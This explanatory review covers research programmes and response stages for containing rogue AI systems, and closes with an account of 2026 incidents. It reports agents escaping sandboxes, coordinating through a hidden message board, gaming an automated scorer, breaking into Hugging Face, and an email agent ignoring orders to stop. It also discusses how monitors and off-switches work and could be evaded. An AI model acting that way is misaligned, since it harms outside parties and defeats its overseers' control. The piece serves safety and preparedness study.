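# Countermeasures against rogue AI systems: proposed research programmes and how to evaluate them

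## What a rogue AI is and the stages of responding to one

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues harmful ends outside the control of its developer and operator, whether or not anyone intended it to. Most work on the danger aims to prevent it by training systems to behave well and testing them before release. A much smaller literature, most of it published since 2025, covers what companies, infrastructure operators and governments could do once prevention has failed. These steps, called countermeasures, range from unplugging a single machine to shutting down the internet.

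Most of the systems in question are agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can take many steps by themselves, such as running code or sending messages. A sandbox is a closed test environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Compute is that hardware and time on it. Much of the thinking about countermeasures is based on the fact that weights are files that copy easily, while compute sits in a building and draws power.

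Agents can do more and more work without help, though how much is disputed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the independent evaluator METR, reports that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. METR assesses models partly by the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a person would need. That doesn't show how long an agent could keep itself running on the open internet. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) objects that real work is far messier than benchmarks. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figures for work inside the company, and 41 times longer than Google's. Neither kind of figure transfers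 cleanly to a rogue AI, because a system with a thousand copies can make progress even if it fails most of the time, while one that has to stay hidden may be exposed by its first mistake.

### What counts as rogue

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has defined "rogue AI" in two ways. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he applies the term to powerful and dangerous systems that attempt to carry out harmful goals, whether or not humans intended the outcome. In his blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could act in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity.

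Definitions also differ between two papers from RAND, an American research institute. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, defines loss of control as an event in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that developers or users did not intend, and a rogue AI as whatever system is responsible. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, describe a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an expert group that Bengio chairs, has the strictest definition, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly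 or impossible".

A small incident shows why the choice matters. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI agent started deleting the emails of Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave properly, in bulk. Yue had told it not to act without approval. It kept going despite repeated instructions to stop, until Yue shut it down.

| Definition | What has to be true | The email agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
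| Bengio | A powerful, dangerous system attempts harmful goals, intended or not | No. Nothing suggests a harmful goal, or much power |
| Vermeer | A system operates in unintended ways and outside human control | Yes, until Yue cut it off |
| Somani and colleagues | Oversight fails, with potentially catastrophic consequences | No. The loss was some emails |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Nobody has control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No. One person regained it |

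Vermeer accepts that broad definition, notes that incidents will vary widely in severity, and restricts the analysis to the worst of them. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 has an even looser definition, which includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quote the bill in a review of definitions. They warn that without a usable definition, people will raise the alarm over small mishaps and others will then dismiss the whole danger as speculative.

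Suppose instead that somebody had built the agent to wipe the inboxes of every hospital in a country and could still switch it off. Under Bengio's 2023 article, it would be a rogue AI if it was powerful enough, because human intent makes no difference there. It would not be one under Vermeer's definition, because the user intended the behaviour. It would also not be loss of control in the international report's sense, because somebody has control. If the builder then lost the off switch, the case would meet the international report's definition once regaining control became extremely costly. Vermeer's definition, read literally, would still exclude it because the agent is doing what its user wanted. Responders would hardly care what the user wanted, so it seems better for the definition of a rogue AI to include loss of control but not intent.

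The international report's definition of loss of control is the most useful to a defender, because the phrase "extremely costly" leaves room for recovery. Stix and colleagues read the previous edition, along with several other documents, as describing control lost with no clear path back. The phrase also makes the definition depend on the defender, because the same escaped system might be extremely costly to stop in a country with no plan but less so in a country that had rehearsed.

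Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), rather than setting a single threshold. A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain, as with the email agent. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, up to human extinction. They concede that the boundaries are inexact. Countermeasures have the most to offer in the bounded grade, because they are barely needed for a deviation and nobody would be left to apply them after extinction.

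### Misuse, malfunction and the missing owner

A system that malfunctions in the ordinary way has an owner, whom a regulator or court can order to switch it off and who is able to comply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such failures separately, as reliability problems. In its account, today's systems sometimes produce unwanted results, whereas loss of control would require much more capable systems that also undermine the oversight around them.

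In deliberate misuse, a person also controls the system, but is unwilling to stop it. The police can arrest the operator and seize the accounts, and the system stops once they hold the controls. When control is lost, the developer can't carry out an order to shut the system down, but a third party may still be able to. If the system runs in a commercial data centre, for example, the company that owns the building can cut the power. Much of the legal difficulty in shutting down a rogue AI comes from having to go through such third parties.

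The categories overlap. For example, someone could misuse a system by instructing it to undermine human control, which could lead to loss of control. The more common worry, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. Stix and colleagues add "pure malfunctions", faults with no misaligned goal behind them, and argue that these could cause loss of control even if researchers had solved alignment.

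*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes adversarial from accidental loss of control, a difference that affects the response. In adversarial loss of control, a system works against the people trying to stop it, and only this kind involves a rogue AI in the strict sense. Accidental loss of control comes from the way systems fit together, for example when many agents interact faster than humans can supervise, or when a society depends on AI for so long that it can no longer switch it off. The two can look alike in the first hours, so responders may have to act before they know which one they are facing.

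### Where prevention ends

Prevention covers training, testing and sandboxes, and each has known weaknesses. Training can't rule out pure malfunctions. Testing has become less informative because models now regularly identify test prompts as tests and may behave differently in use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Sandboxes can fail to contain models. In 2026, according to an op-ed from US Representative Lieu's office, OpenAI models reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability and hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

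Good rules wouldn't close all of these gaps. Bengio points out that some jurisdictions will have weak regulation, that companies and armed forces under competitive pressure may skimp on safety, and that terrorists will ignore the rules. He therefore calls for research on a "Plan B". By 2026 the idea had become mainstream. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made societal resilience a fourth area of research alongside risk assessment, development and control, on the grounds that preventing harm was no longer enough by itself.

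Vermeer finds the available worldwide countermeasures unreliable and concludes that preventing the worst scenario matters most. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), by contrast, finds loss of control scenarios only weakly plausible and recommends continuing to monitor the abilities that could lead to them. Public bodies also have many other AI risks to pay for. Together, these points are a fair argument against spending heavily on the most extreme measures, but a weaker one against cheap measures. Gruetzemacher, for example, compares automatic cut-offs for AI systems to the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, which exchanges maintain without expecting a crash in any given week.

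### The stages of a response

Responders to computer break-ins already follow a standard sequence. In a 2012 guide from NIST, the US standards agency, the stages are preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and a final review. Gruetzemacher adapts this sequence to AI by making verification a separate stage and separating containment from what the paper calls threat neutralisation.

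Preparation means deciding in advance who may order a shutdown, on what evidence and by what means. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no common framework for governments to follow. Without such a framework, responders have to argue about who has authority at the start of each later stage.

Detection depends on preparation because someone has to be keeping records before there is anything to notice. Somani and colleagues observe that detection relies mainly on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with little independent checking. When a model's weights are public, anyone can run and modify the model without being monitored.

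After an alarm, the verification stage establishes whether an AI is behind the activity, whose it is, and whether its operator can still stop it. Responders can use only the evidence preserved during detection, such as logs, network addresses and account details. What they find guides their choice of containment measures. For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic and easy to reset, because the problem ends once the systems stop reacting to each other. For adversarial incidents, he recommends escalating measures that stay in force until responders have confirmed that the threat is gone.

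Gruetzemacher wants a response that still works when detection and verification are poor, since some incidents may unfold faster than people can make decisions. This is in tension with the extremely high confidence required for the harshest measures, such as shutting off power across whole regions. Those measures are for the incidents that leave the least time for verification, and Gruetzemacher admits that such confidence may not come quickly.

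Containment stops the system from acting or spreading further. It requires a list, drawn up during verification, of the things the system depends on. Gruetzemacher names five kinds of dependency: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities and power. A contained system may still exist, but it can't act freely.

Neutralisation removes the surviving copies and whatever access the system still has. Containment must hold until the search is finished, which could take far longer than people want to go without a network. Lifting it early allows any remaining copies to spread again. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, a system has hidden its weights across household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when restrictions ease.

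Recovery restores what the attack and the shutdown have broken. Ideally it starts after neutralisation, but Gruetzemacher allows it to start while the AI is only contained. In that case, some networks stay disconnected or people replace the suspect hardware.

In an ordinary break-in, one company's security team can often handle every stage of the response on machines the company owns. When a rogue AI is running on other people's machines, developers, cloud providers, network operators and governments each handle part of the response, and each handover takes time.

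### Three cases

How hard these stages are depends on where the system is and what it can do. Three cases cover most of the range.

In some cases, an agent exceeds its task on a known machine. Examples include Yue's email agent and what Gruetzemacher calls a "nuisance rogue", a system that resists shutdown but lacks the ability or access that would make it hard to contain. A person may detect the problem by looking at a screen and contain it by closing a program. The stricter definitions don't count this as loss of control. These cases matter because they already happen, so people can practise the stages of response on real events.

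*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), identifies the case in which a power shutdown would be most wanted as a moderately capable system that runs on identifiable hardware and that its developer cannot stop. It concludes that US officials could not lawfully carry out such a shutdown quickly. The developer could probably stop a weaker system alone, and a stronger one might already have copies elsewhere. Unlike with the email agent, time matters here. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which a highly capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that responders can find.

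Vermeer assumes a rogue AI that is, or soon will be, globally distributed and that poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and to the US government's ability to function. Such a system might be deeply integrated with key infrastructure and able to survive without human maintainers. Nobody has faced anything like it, so the evidence comes from analysis and exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants, acting as senior US national security officials, had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

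A rogue AI need not be very capable to spread widely. Gruetzemacher also considers a swarm of fairly unsophisticated agents that copy themselves across cloud services and consumer devices. Each agent would be a weak opponent on its own, but their number and constant copying would make them hard to eradicate.

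## The research programmes proposed since 2023

In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio asked a US Senate subcommittee to support countermeasures as a separate field of research. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) recommends faster regulation, open research on AI safety and governance, and immediate investment in countermeasures, some of them classified. He wanted the three together to receive funding on the scale of the space programme or nuclear technology.

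Bengio's testimony lists four conditions for an AI to cause major harm: somebody has access to a powerful system, its goals differ from what people intended, it is clever enough to plan, and it has scope to act in the world. Once a rogue AI is loose, the first three conditions already hold, so countermeasures mostly target the fourth, which Bengio takes to include society's ability to prevent or limit the harm.

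Later proposals have come from a US weapons laboratory, several think tanks and a conference in Singapore. They differ over who should do the work and how much of it the public should see.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Nine days after the hearing, Bengio separated open research from secret research more sharply in the *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), addressed to a committee that advises the US government on AI. He proposed that academic laboratories research AI safety and governance and publish their results, while a separate network does classified work on countermeasures. His September article in the *Journal of Democracy* has the fullest version of the plan.

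The network would mainly build "defensive AIs" able to outmatch a rogue one. Bengio suggests, for example, that millions of computer viruses coordinated in a way no human team could devise would overwhelm defences designed against human attackers. He reasons that it makes sense to have help that is smarter than humans when the enemy is too. The laboratories would also work with national security agencies to identify weak points and deploy defences across the member countries.

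The article mostly sets out a design for institutions and gives detailed reasons for it. It includes very little about how a defensive AI would find or stop a rogue system.

Bengio wants several laboratories partly because research goes faster when groups try different approaches, as a handful of laboratories did in the early years of deep learning. Placing them in several democracies also protects the work if one of those countries stops being a democracy. The most important reason is that if one laboratory accidentally creates a rogue AI, and the laboratories have been sharing their progress, that AI will face several others at least as capable. A rogue AI from a laboratory far ahead of the rest would face no AI as capable as itself.

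He gives two reasons for secrecy. First, a rogue AI with internet access, or a human attacker, could read published defences and design attacks to get round them. Second, the defensive AIs have to be more capable than the rogue ones. He expects people to build rogue AIs from the latest published research, so the defenders need unpublished advances.

The second reason is demanding because a rogue AI might escape from a leading company and run on that company's unpublished methods. The network would then have to be ahead of the companies' own research as well as published research. Bengio's comparison with the space programme starts to look realistic in that case, and the network's own systems would be more dangerous.

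Bengio proposes multilateral oversight to prevent an arms race and to keep any one government or company from taking over the work. The laboratories would be independent nonprofits, funded mostly by governments. Companies would face pressure to cut corners on safety and to keep discoveries from each other. Governments might want to use the results against foreign rivals or domestic opponents. Member countries would therefore negotiate the funding jointly and forbid the laboratories to seek military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and could pool computing resources. It would have links to a body such as the United Nations so that poorer countries were not shut out. Some safety methods would go to every country, including those outside the coalition.

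### The dispute over secrecy

A laboratory that builds very capable AIs to fight rogue ones may produce a rogue AI itself. Bengio acknowledges this risk and writes that nobody yet knows how to build a system guaranteed to be safe. His testimony calls for high security and audits, but for protection he relies mainly on having several laboratories. More laboratories make accidents more likely, which his plan accepts in exchange for a better chance of surviving each one. If each of five laboratories independently had a 2% chance of creating a rogue AI, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%.

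The exchange is worthwhile only if the other laboratories' AIs continue to defend humanity. They might not, because laboratories that share progress will also share mistakes, and a flaw in a common training method could affect every defender at once. Fully independent methods would reduce that danger but could let one laboratory pull ahead of the rest, which the sharing was supposed to prevent. Bengio asks for both shared progress and diverse approaches without saying how to balance them.

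Bengio is more thorough about concentrated power. He warns that if only a few laboratories may work with the most dangerous systems, whoever controls them could hold "dangerously excessive power". The nonprofit status, the ban on seeking dominance and the multilateral checks are all meant to address this risk. They may reassure the members, but it is harder to see how they would reassure anyone else. In the NAIAC statement, Bengio suggests "maybe Five Eyes" as partners, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If those countries ran a secret programme to build AIs stronger than anything published, the Chinese government would struggle to tell whether its purpose was defence or dominance.

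The same statement says the immediate priority should be talks with China, aimed at common standards and a commitment not to use powerful AI to attack or destabilise each other. Setting up the network before these talks could start the race it was meant to prevent. Bengio has kept returning to this danger. His December 2025 essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists concentration of power among strong actors, alongside rogue AI, as a category of catastrophic risk.

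Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from criticising the work. The testimony proposes audits under safety rules set by the participating governments and the international community. Auditors could check whether a laboratory follows these rules, but they are a poor substitute for the many researchers who find errors in published work.

How much secrecy is justified depends on the defence. A list of the signs that monitors look for loses much of its value once the adversary has read it. By contrast, Gruetzemacher suggests robots that stop working unless human-controlled hardware keeps sending them a cryptographic authorisation. If the design is sound, it should work even against an AI that knows every detail. Gruetzemacher also hopes that strong defences would deter an AI from attempting a takeover, but they can do so only if the AI knows about them. It seems sensible to classify detection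 methods and response plans, and to publish engineering designs so that outsiders can look for flaws. Bengio partly supports this approach, since he refers in his testimony to "shared as well as classified" countermeasures.

A promise of rescue could also weaken prevention, as insurance can make people careless. Bengio responds that regulation cannot be foolproof, and that governments must act on all three of his recommendations. That explains why both prevention and countermeasures are needed, but politicians may not fund both. Gruetzemacher recommends resilience, meaning infrastructure and institutions that can withstand an attack or a shutdown, partly because it is politically easier than slowing AI development. That is a good reason to start on it, but it might also lead a government to do it instead of something harder. Classifying the results would make the problem worse. Vermeer's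 public finding that the available worldwide measures are unreliable gives nobody an excuse to relax, but if a programme were secret, most officials might assume that somebody had a solution.

Bengio's own work has since moved towards prevention. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on what he calls "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action violates any plausible reading of the safety rules, and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

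LawZero is a nonprofit, as Bengio wanted in 2023, but it is not a network of classified laboratories. Its guardrail also works only on agents whose actions pass through it, and an escaped agent would have no reason to submit its plans. LawZero's work could contribute to countermeasures less directly. In 2023 Bengio did not know how to build a powerful defender that would not go rogue itself, and a system without goals might be one. It would still need people or agents to carry out its advice, and people may be too slow in a fast attack.

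### Monitoring, tracking and prepared teams

Bengio also helped to plan a much more open agenda. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. The planning committee included researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed. In the resulting *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) look for work that rivals would want to share. Their model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but collaborate on safety information. They suggest that AI developers could similarly share records of serious incidents, because a disaster at one developer harms them all.

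Much of what the agenda offers defenders would help them find out what is running and where. Mechanisms built into chips could show data centre owners who is running what on their hardware, and could halt a job that failed an authentication check. Researchers could also track where AI hardware ends up, including hardware traded illegally. Agents could carry credentials that websites check, and logs of the agents' actions would help investigators after an incident.

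Attribution means establishing which system, and which developer or operator, is behind an action. Tracing model provenance, meaning which model a system is based on and where that model came from, would help with this. One method is to hide a watermark in a model's weights. Song and colleagues concede that people can get round such watermarks, and they leave open how well the marks survive further training. They compare watermarks to fingerprints, which help the police even though burglars can wear gloves. The comparison holds best for careless adversaries, since an AI that was trying to hide might well remove its watermark first. But many of the weaker systems discussed as rogue AIs might not be able to.

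The agenda also covers off-switches and emergency response. Shutting down a system is hard when it runs in many places, or when it is doing something that cannot simply stop, such as driving a car, and a second system must be built to take over. The agenda calls for research on isolating compromised parts of a system while its critical functions continue. It also calls for research on preventing a capable AI from exploiting the emergency mechanism, since an off-switch could be used to cause harm if the wrong party controlled it.

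The 2025 edition has only a short passage on societal resilience, calling for stronger economic, biological and information security infrastructure and for clear coordination when something goes wrong. The 2026 edition made resilience one of the main areas of research. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, Jackson (2026) links resilience to national competitiveness. He expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, so the value a country gets from AI will depend on more than the size of the possible benefits. This argument may persuade a finance ministry that has no interest in rogue AI.

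The Singapore agenda excludes policy, so it lists many tasks but rarely specifies which organisation should carry them out. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) is much more specific. It comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, and calls for the government to build its own capabilities alongside those of the AI companies.

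Generous and colleagues start from the premise that deterrence may fail. Deterring a country works because its leaders can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change course. A rogue AI that could copy itself and secure its own computing and energy might not respond to sanctions, lawsuits or even force. This argument is about the threat of punishment, so it is compatible with Gruetzemacher's hope of deterring a takeover by making it less likely to succeed. A lower chance of success should matter to any system that plans ahead, whether or not it fears punishment.

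Generous and colleagues list three needs:

- Disciplined monitoring, including an air-gapped machine (one with no connection to outside networks) on which researchers could study rogue AI in realistic environments.
- Stronger operational security, because developers now train AI on the methods that defenders use to detect malicious behaviour and on public discussion of how to counter it. The authors compare this to handing an adversary the war plans.
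- Dedicated teams and resources, in place before a malicious AI escapes human control.

They add that all three would need legislation. The teams are the least controversial item. Every later stage of a response goes faster if the people involved already know each other and have their equipment ready, and they could practise on minor incidents in the meantime.

The isolated machine is a better place to study a dangerous system than a laboratory with an internet connection, and it could show how a system behaves when nobody stops it. But it is hard to make realistic, because it needs a convincing imitation of the internet, with websites, other users and things to steal, and models have become good at recognising tests. Bad behaviour on the machine would therefore be more informative than good behaviour, which may only mean that the model recognised the test.

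Keeping defensive plans out of training data is a narrower form of secrecy than Bengio's, and in one way a better one, because people could still read and criticise the plans. But it works only if every developer cooperates, including foreign developers and those who release their models' weights. It also doesn't stop an agent from finding the plans by searching the web, where the paper suggesting this approach and the other plans described here are already available. Filtering training data therefore won't be enough for anything that has to stay secret.

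The paper is mainly about hostile states, and rogue AI is a small part of it. Its largest recommendation is a new "AI Factory for Defense Science" at the national laboratories, where large numbers of agents would search for new threats. The authors would benefit from this recommendation, so it deserves some caution, but the three needs do not depend on it.

### Planning for an emergency

Another group of proposals treats a rogue AI as an emergency to plan for, like an epidemic or a terrorist attack. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to the US federal government in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, with loss of control as one of three scenarios. They borrowed from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning because people in those fields prepare for threats whose nature and timing they don't know.

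RAND developed the idea the following year. Somani and colleagues found several gaps, such as the lack of any agreed threshold for an emergency. They recommend that AI developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures that are quick and flexible. Governments should track compute, consider making incident reports mandatory, and give developers' employees a protected way to raise concerns. Governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.

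Somani and colleagues are less specific about containment. They regard ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection as essential but possibly insufficient, and ask developers and researchers to find better methods. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Their plan therefore depends on early detection, which they describe as fragmented. The most useful parts in the short term are probably those that need no new science, such as having developers rehearse whom to call.

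In a second RAND paper from 2025, *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started*, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that such planning is urgent. According to Gruetzemacher, their outline concentrates on the institutions and governance that a response would need. This is a sensible place to begin, because a working off-switch helps a government little if there is no agreement about who may use it.

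Interest in emergency planning extends beyond the US. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for monitoring and prevention. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats this as a sign that the Chinese authorities are taking catastrophic AI risks seriously. That may be right, but the listing doesn't specify how to respond to an incident, and "AI security" could cover much besides rogue AI.

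Stix and colleagues' *Loss of Control Playbook* has more to offer before an incident than during one. Researchers can't yet say which abilities in a model would lead to loss of control, so the playbook concentrates on what the people deploying it can already change: the setting it works in, the tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. The playbook applies the "principle of least privilege", a standard rule in computer security that a system should get only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that schedules hospital appointments may need to read a calendar but doesn't need to delete patient records.

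These steps are preventive, but they would also help responders. If an agent never had a company's cloud passwords, the people trying to contain it have fewer places to search.

Stix and colleagues don't expect such restraint to last, because companies and governments will want to give better systems more access, and future systems may persuade people to grant it or find ways to take it. They argue that society will eventually enter a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI has, or could get, everything it needs to cause loss of control. Misaligned goals or a malfunction could then trigger that loss. Since nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction, they conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" and that most paths end in loss of control.

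The argument does not support so strong a conclusion. If every deployment carried at least some fixed risk, however small, an incident would become almost certain over enough deployments. But if the risk started at 1% and halved with each new generation of systems, the total over all future generations would stay below 2%. The long-run risk depends on whether safeguards improve faster than systems gain power and access, and the paper can't settle that because it deliberately avoids estimating probabilities. Its practical advice requires only that nobody can rule out a serious incident, which seems plainly true.

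They recommend layers of defence for a world in that state, including close monitoring and "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans". They don't write such a plan themselves but refer readers to Somani, Boudreaux and Vermeer, who mostly describe what a plan would need.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published two papers on loss of control in 2026. Gruetzemacher describes the first, by Whittlestone and Hobbs, as a new definition and a way of modelling the threat, with three components: misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment. A corrigible system lets an authorised person correct it or switch it off. If loss of control requires a system to be misaligned, to resist correction and to have enough power to succeed, then a responder needs to remove only one of these conditions. Nobody is likely to retrain an escaped system, so in practice the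 responder has to reduce its power. The second paper, by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone, examines gaps in how the UK government handles the risk.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs for organisations to monitor, including scheming, deception and the manipulation of human operators. It is meant to help technical staff and executives agree on a response before a system crosses a critical threshold. Such agreement was one of the things Somani and colleagues found missing.

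### Gruetzemacher's framework and the coverage of the stages

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework begins roughly where the emergency plans end. It sorts incidents by the answers to three questions, each of which affects what responders should do.

The first question is whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be impossible, a response plan is useless and the only work worth doing is done beforehand. Gruetzemacher proposes that experts list the scenarios where recovery is impossible, then look for infrastructure changes that would make it possible, even at great cost. He is unsure which organisation could manage such a project.

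The second question is whether the incident is adversarial or accidental, which determines whether the response uses escalating measures or automatic cut-offs. The third is how severe the incident is, which determines the class of containment. Class 0 is limited to roughly one data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions, cutting networks and disabling robots. Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, such as power, across a wide area.

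To help choose a class, Gruetzemacher places hostile systems on a grid, with capability on one axis and how deeply they are embedded in infrastructure on the other. A capable system still in its self-exfiltration window sits in one corner, and the swarm of simple agents sits in the opposite one. The worst case is a system that is both capable and embedded. For accidents, the grid replaces capability with the speed of events and how tightly the systems are linked. The grid could be useful even to somebody who rejects the rest of the framework, since it shows why a single scale from mild to severe would be misleading.

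Gruetzemacher also suggests a rule for when to escalate. A class of containment becomes justified once the damage from the incident reaches about the level that the containment itself would cause. Responders who followed this rule literally would often wait too long, because a shutdown can't undo damage already done. That damage matters mainly as a clue to what is coming. A better test is to shut down when pL is greater than C, where L is the loss a shutdown could avert, p is the probability that it would avert it, and C is the damage the shutdown would cause. If L is 100 times C, a 5% chance of averting the loss is enough, even before the AI has done any harm. Elsewhere in the paper, Gruetzemacher comes closer to this test by comparing the damage from a shutdown with the threat rather than with the damage so far.

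Gruetzemacher wants developers to respond first because he thinks that, without much stronger regulation, only they are likely to stop a hostile system before it needs more than Class 0 measures. He wants each leading developer to write its own plan for such incidents, with internal cut-offs and a procedure for reporting worrying behaviour. If stronger measures are needed, governments take over, and a system spread across borders would force them either to cooperate or to violate each other's sovereignty. Gruetzemacher says that not discussing international coordination is one of the paper's most significant limitations.

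Gruetzemacher also deliberately leaves out detection and verification. This is a serious gap because only verification can answer the second question, whether the incident is hostile or accidental. He acknowledges that telling the two apart is very important in practice, but leaves it to future work. He asks the researchers in this small field to write a joint agenda. That would help, because the existing programmes overlap heavily on the early stages of a response and cover the later stages less.

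In the table, "main" marks a stage that is central to a programme, and "part" marks one that it treats briefly. A dash means that the stage is not among the programme's main subjects. Many of the programmes address preparation. The Singapore agenda contributes the most to verification, through its work on tracking and logs. Only Gruetzemacher discusses at any length how to remove a contained system permanently.

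| Programme | Preparation | Detection | Verification | Containment | Neutralisation | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengio, 2023 | main | – | – | part | – | – |
| Song and colleagues, 2025 | part | main | main | part | – | part |
| Generous and colleagues, 2025 | main | part | – | – | – | – |
| Somani and colleagues, 2025 | main | main | – | part | – | – |
| Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025 | main | part | – | – | – | – |
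| Stix and colleagues, 2025 | main | part | – | part | – | – |
| CLTR, two papers, 2026 | main | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gruetzemacher, 2026 | part | – | – | main | main | main |

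## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were noticed and stopped

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, disclosed that AI agents had attacked outside systems or people during tests of the agents' hacking ability. All three organisations could still switch their agents off, so none of the incidents meets the international report's definition of loss of control. But staff had to notice the activity, work out what was causing it and stop it. The disclosures include times for these steps, sometimes to the minute, which makes them unusually good evidence of how long the early stages of a response take.

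### The alerts before the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. The company had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so it could measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with its normal safeguards.

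The sandboxes shared an internal store from which agents could install software packages. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and agents came to use the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a way through the store to the internet. On the same day, agents in an unrelated job used other people's leaked credentials to create pages on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has found no link to the July attack. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access around this time, but the agents carried on.

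On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

OpenAI therefore had most of the relevant facts 12 days before the attack on outside companies began. One likely reason for the decision is that the test was meant to produce hacking, so an alert about scanning could look like normal test activity. In 2025, Somani and colleagues had found no agreed threshold for an emergency response, and OpenAI lacked one internally. Pausing a test does far less harm than an intrusion into another company, so even a small chance of an intrusion would have justified a pause.

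A pause might not have been enough, since an agent reached the internet again even after the response to the next alert. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and signs that agents had taken over the whole service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July and reported the flaw to the vendor. Tests resumed on 7 July, and an agent was back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

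Repairing the store did not change the models. Some agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board existed, and they soon found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point, although the responders of 27 June had already found it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

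OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, examine the agents' records over six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

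The agents began attacking outsiders on 9 July, when they took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and posted them to the message board. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents tricked one of Hugging Face's servers into disclosing internal credentials, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also copied four private code repositories.

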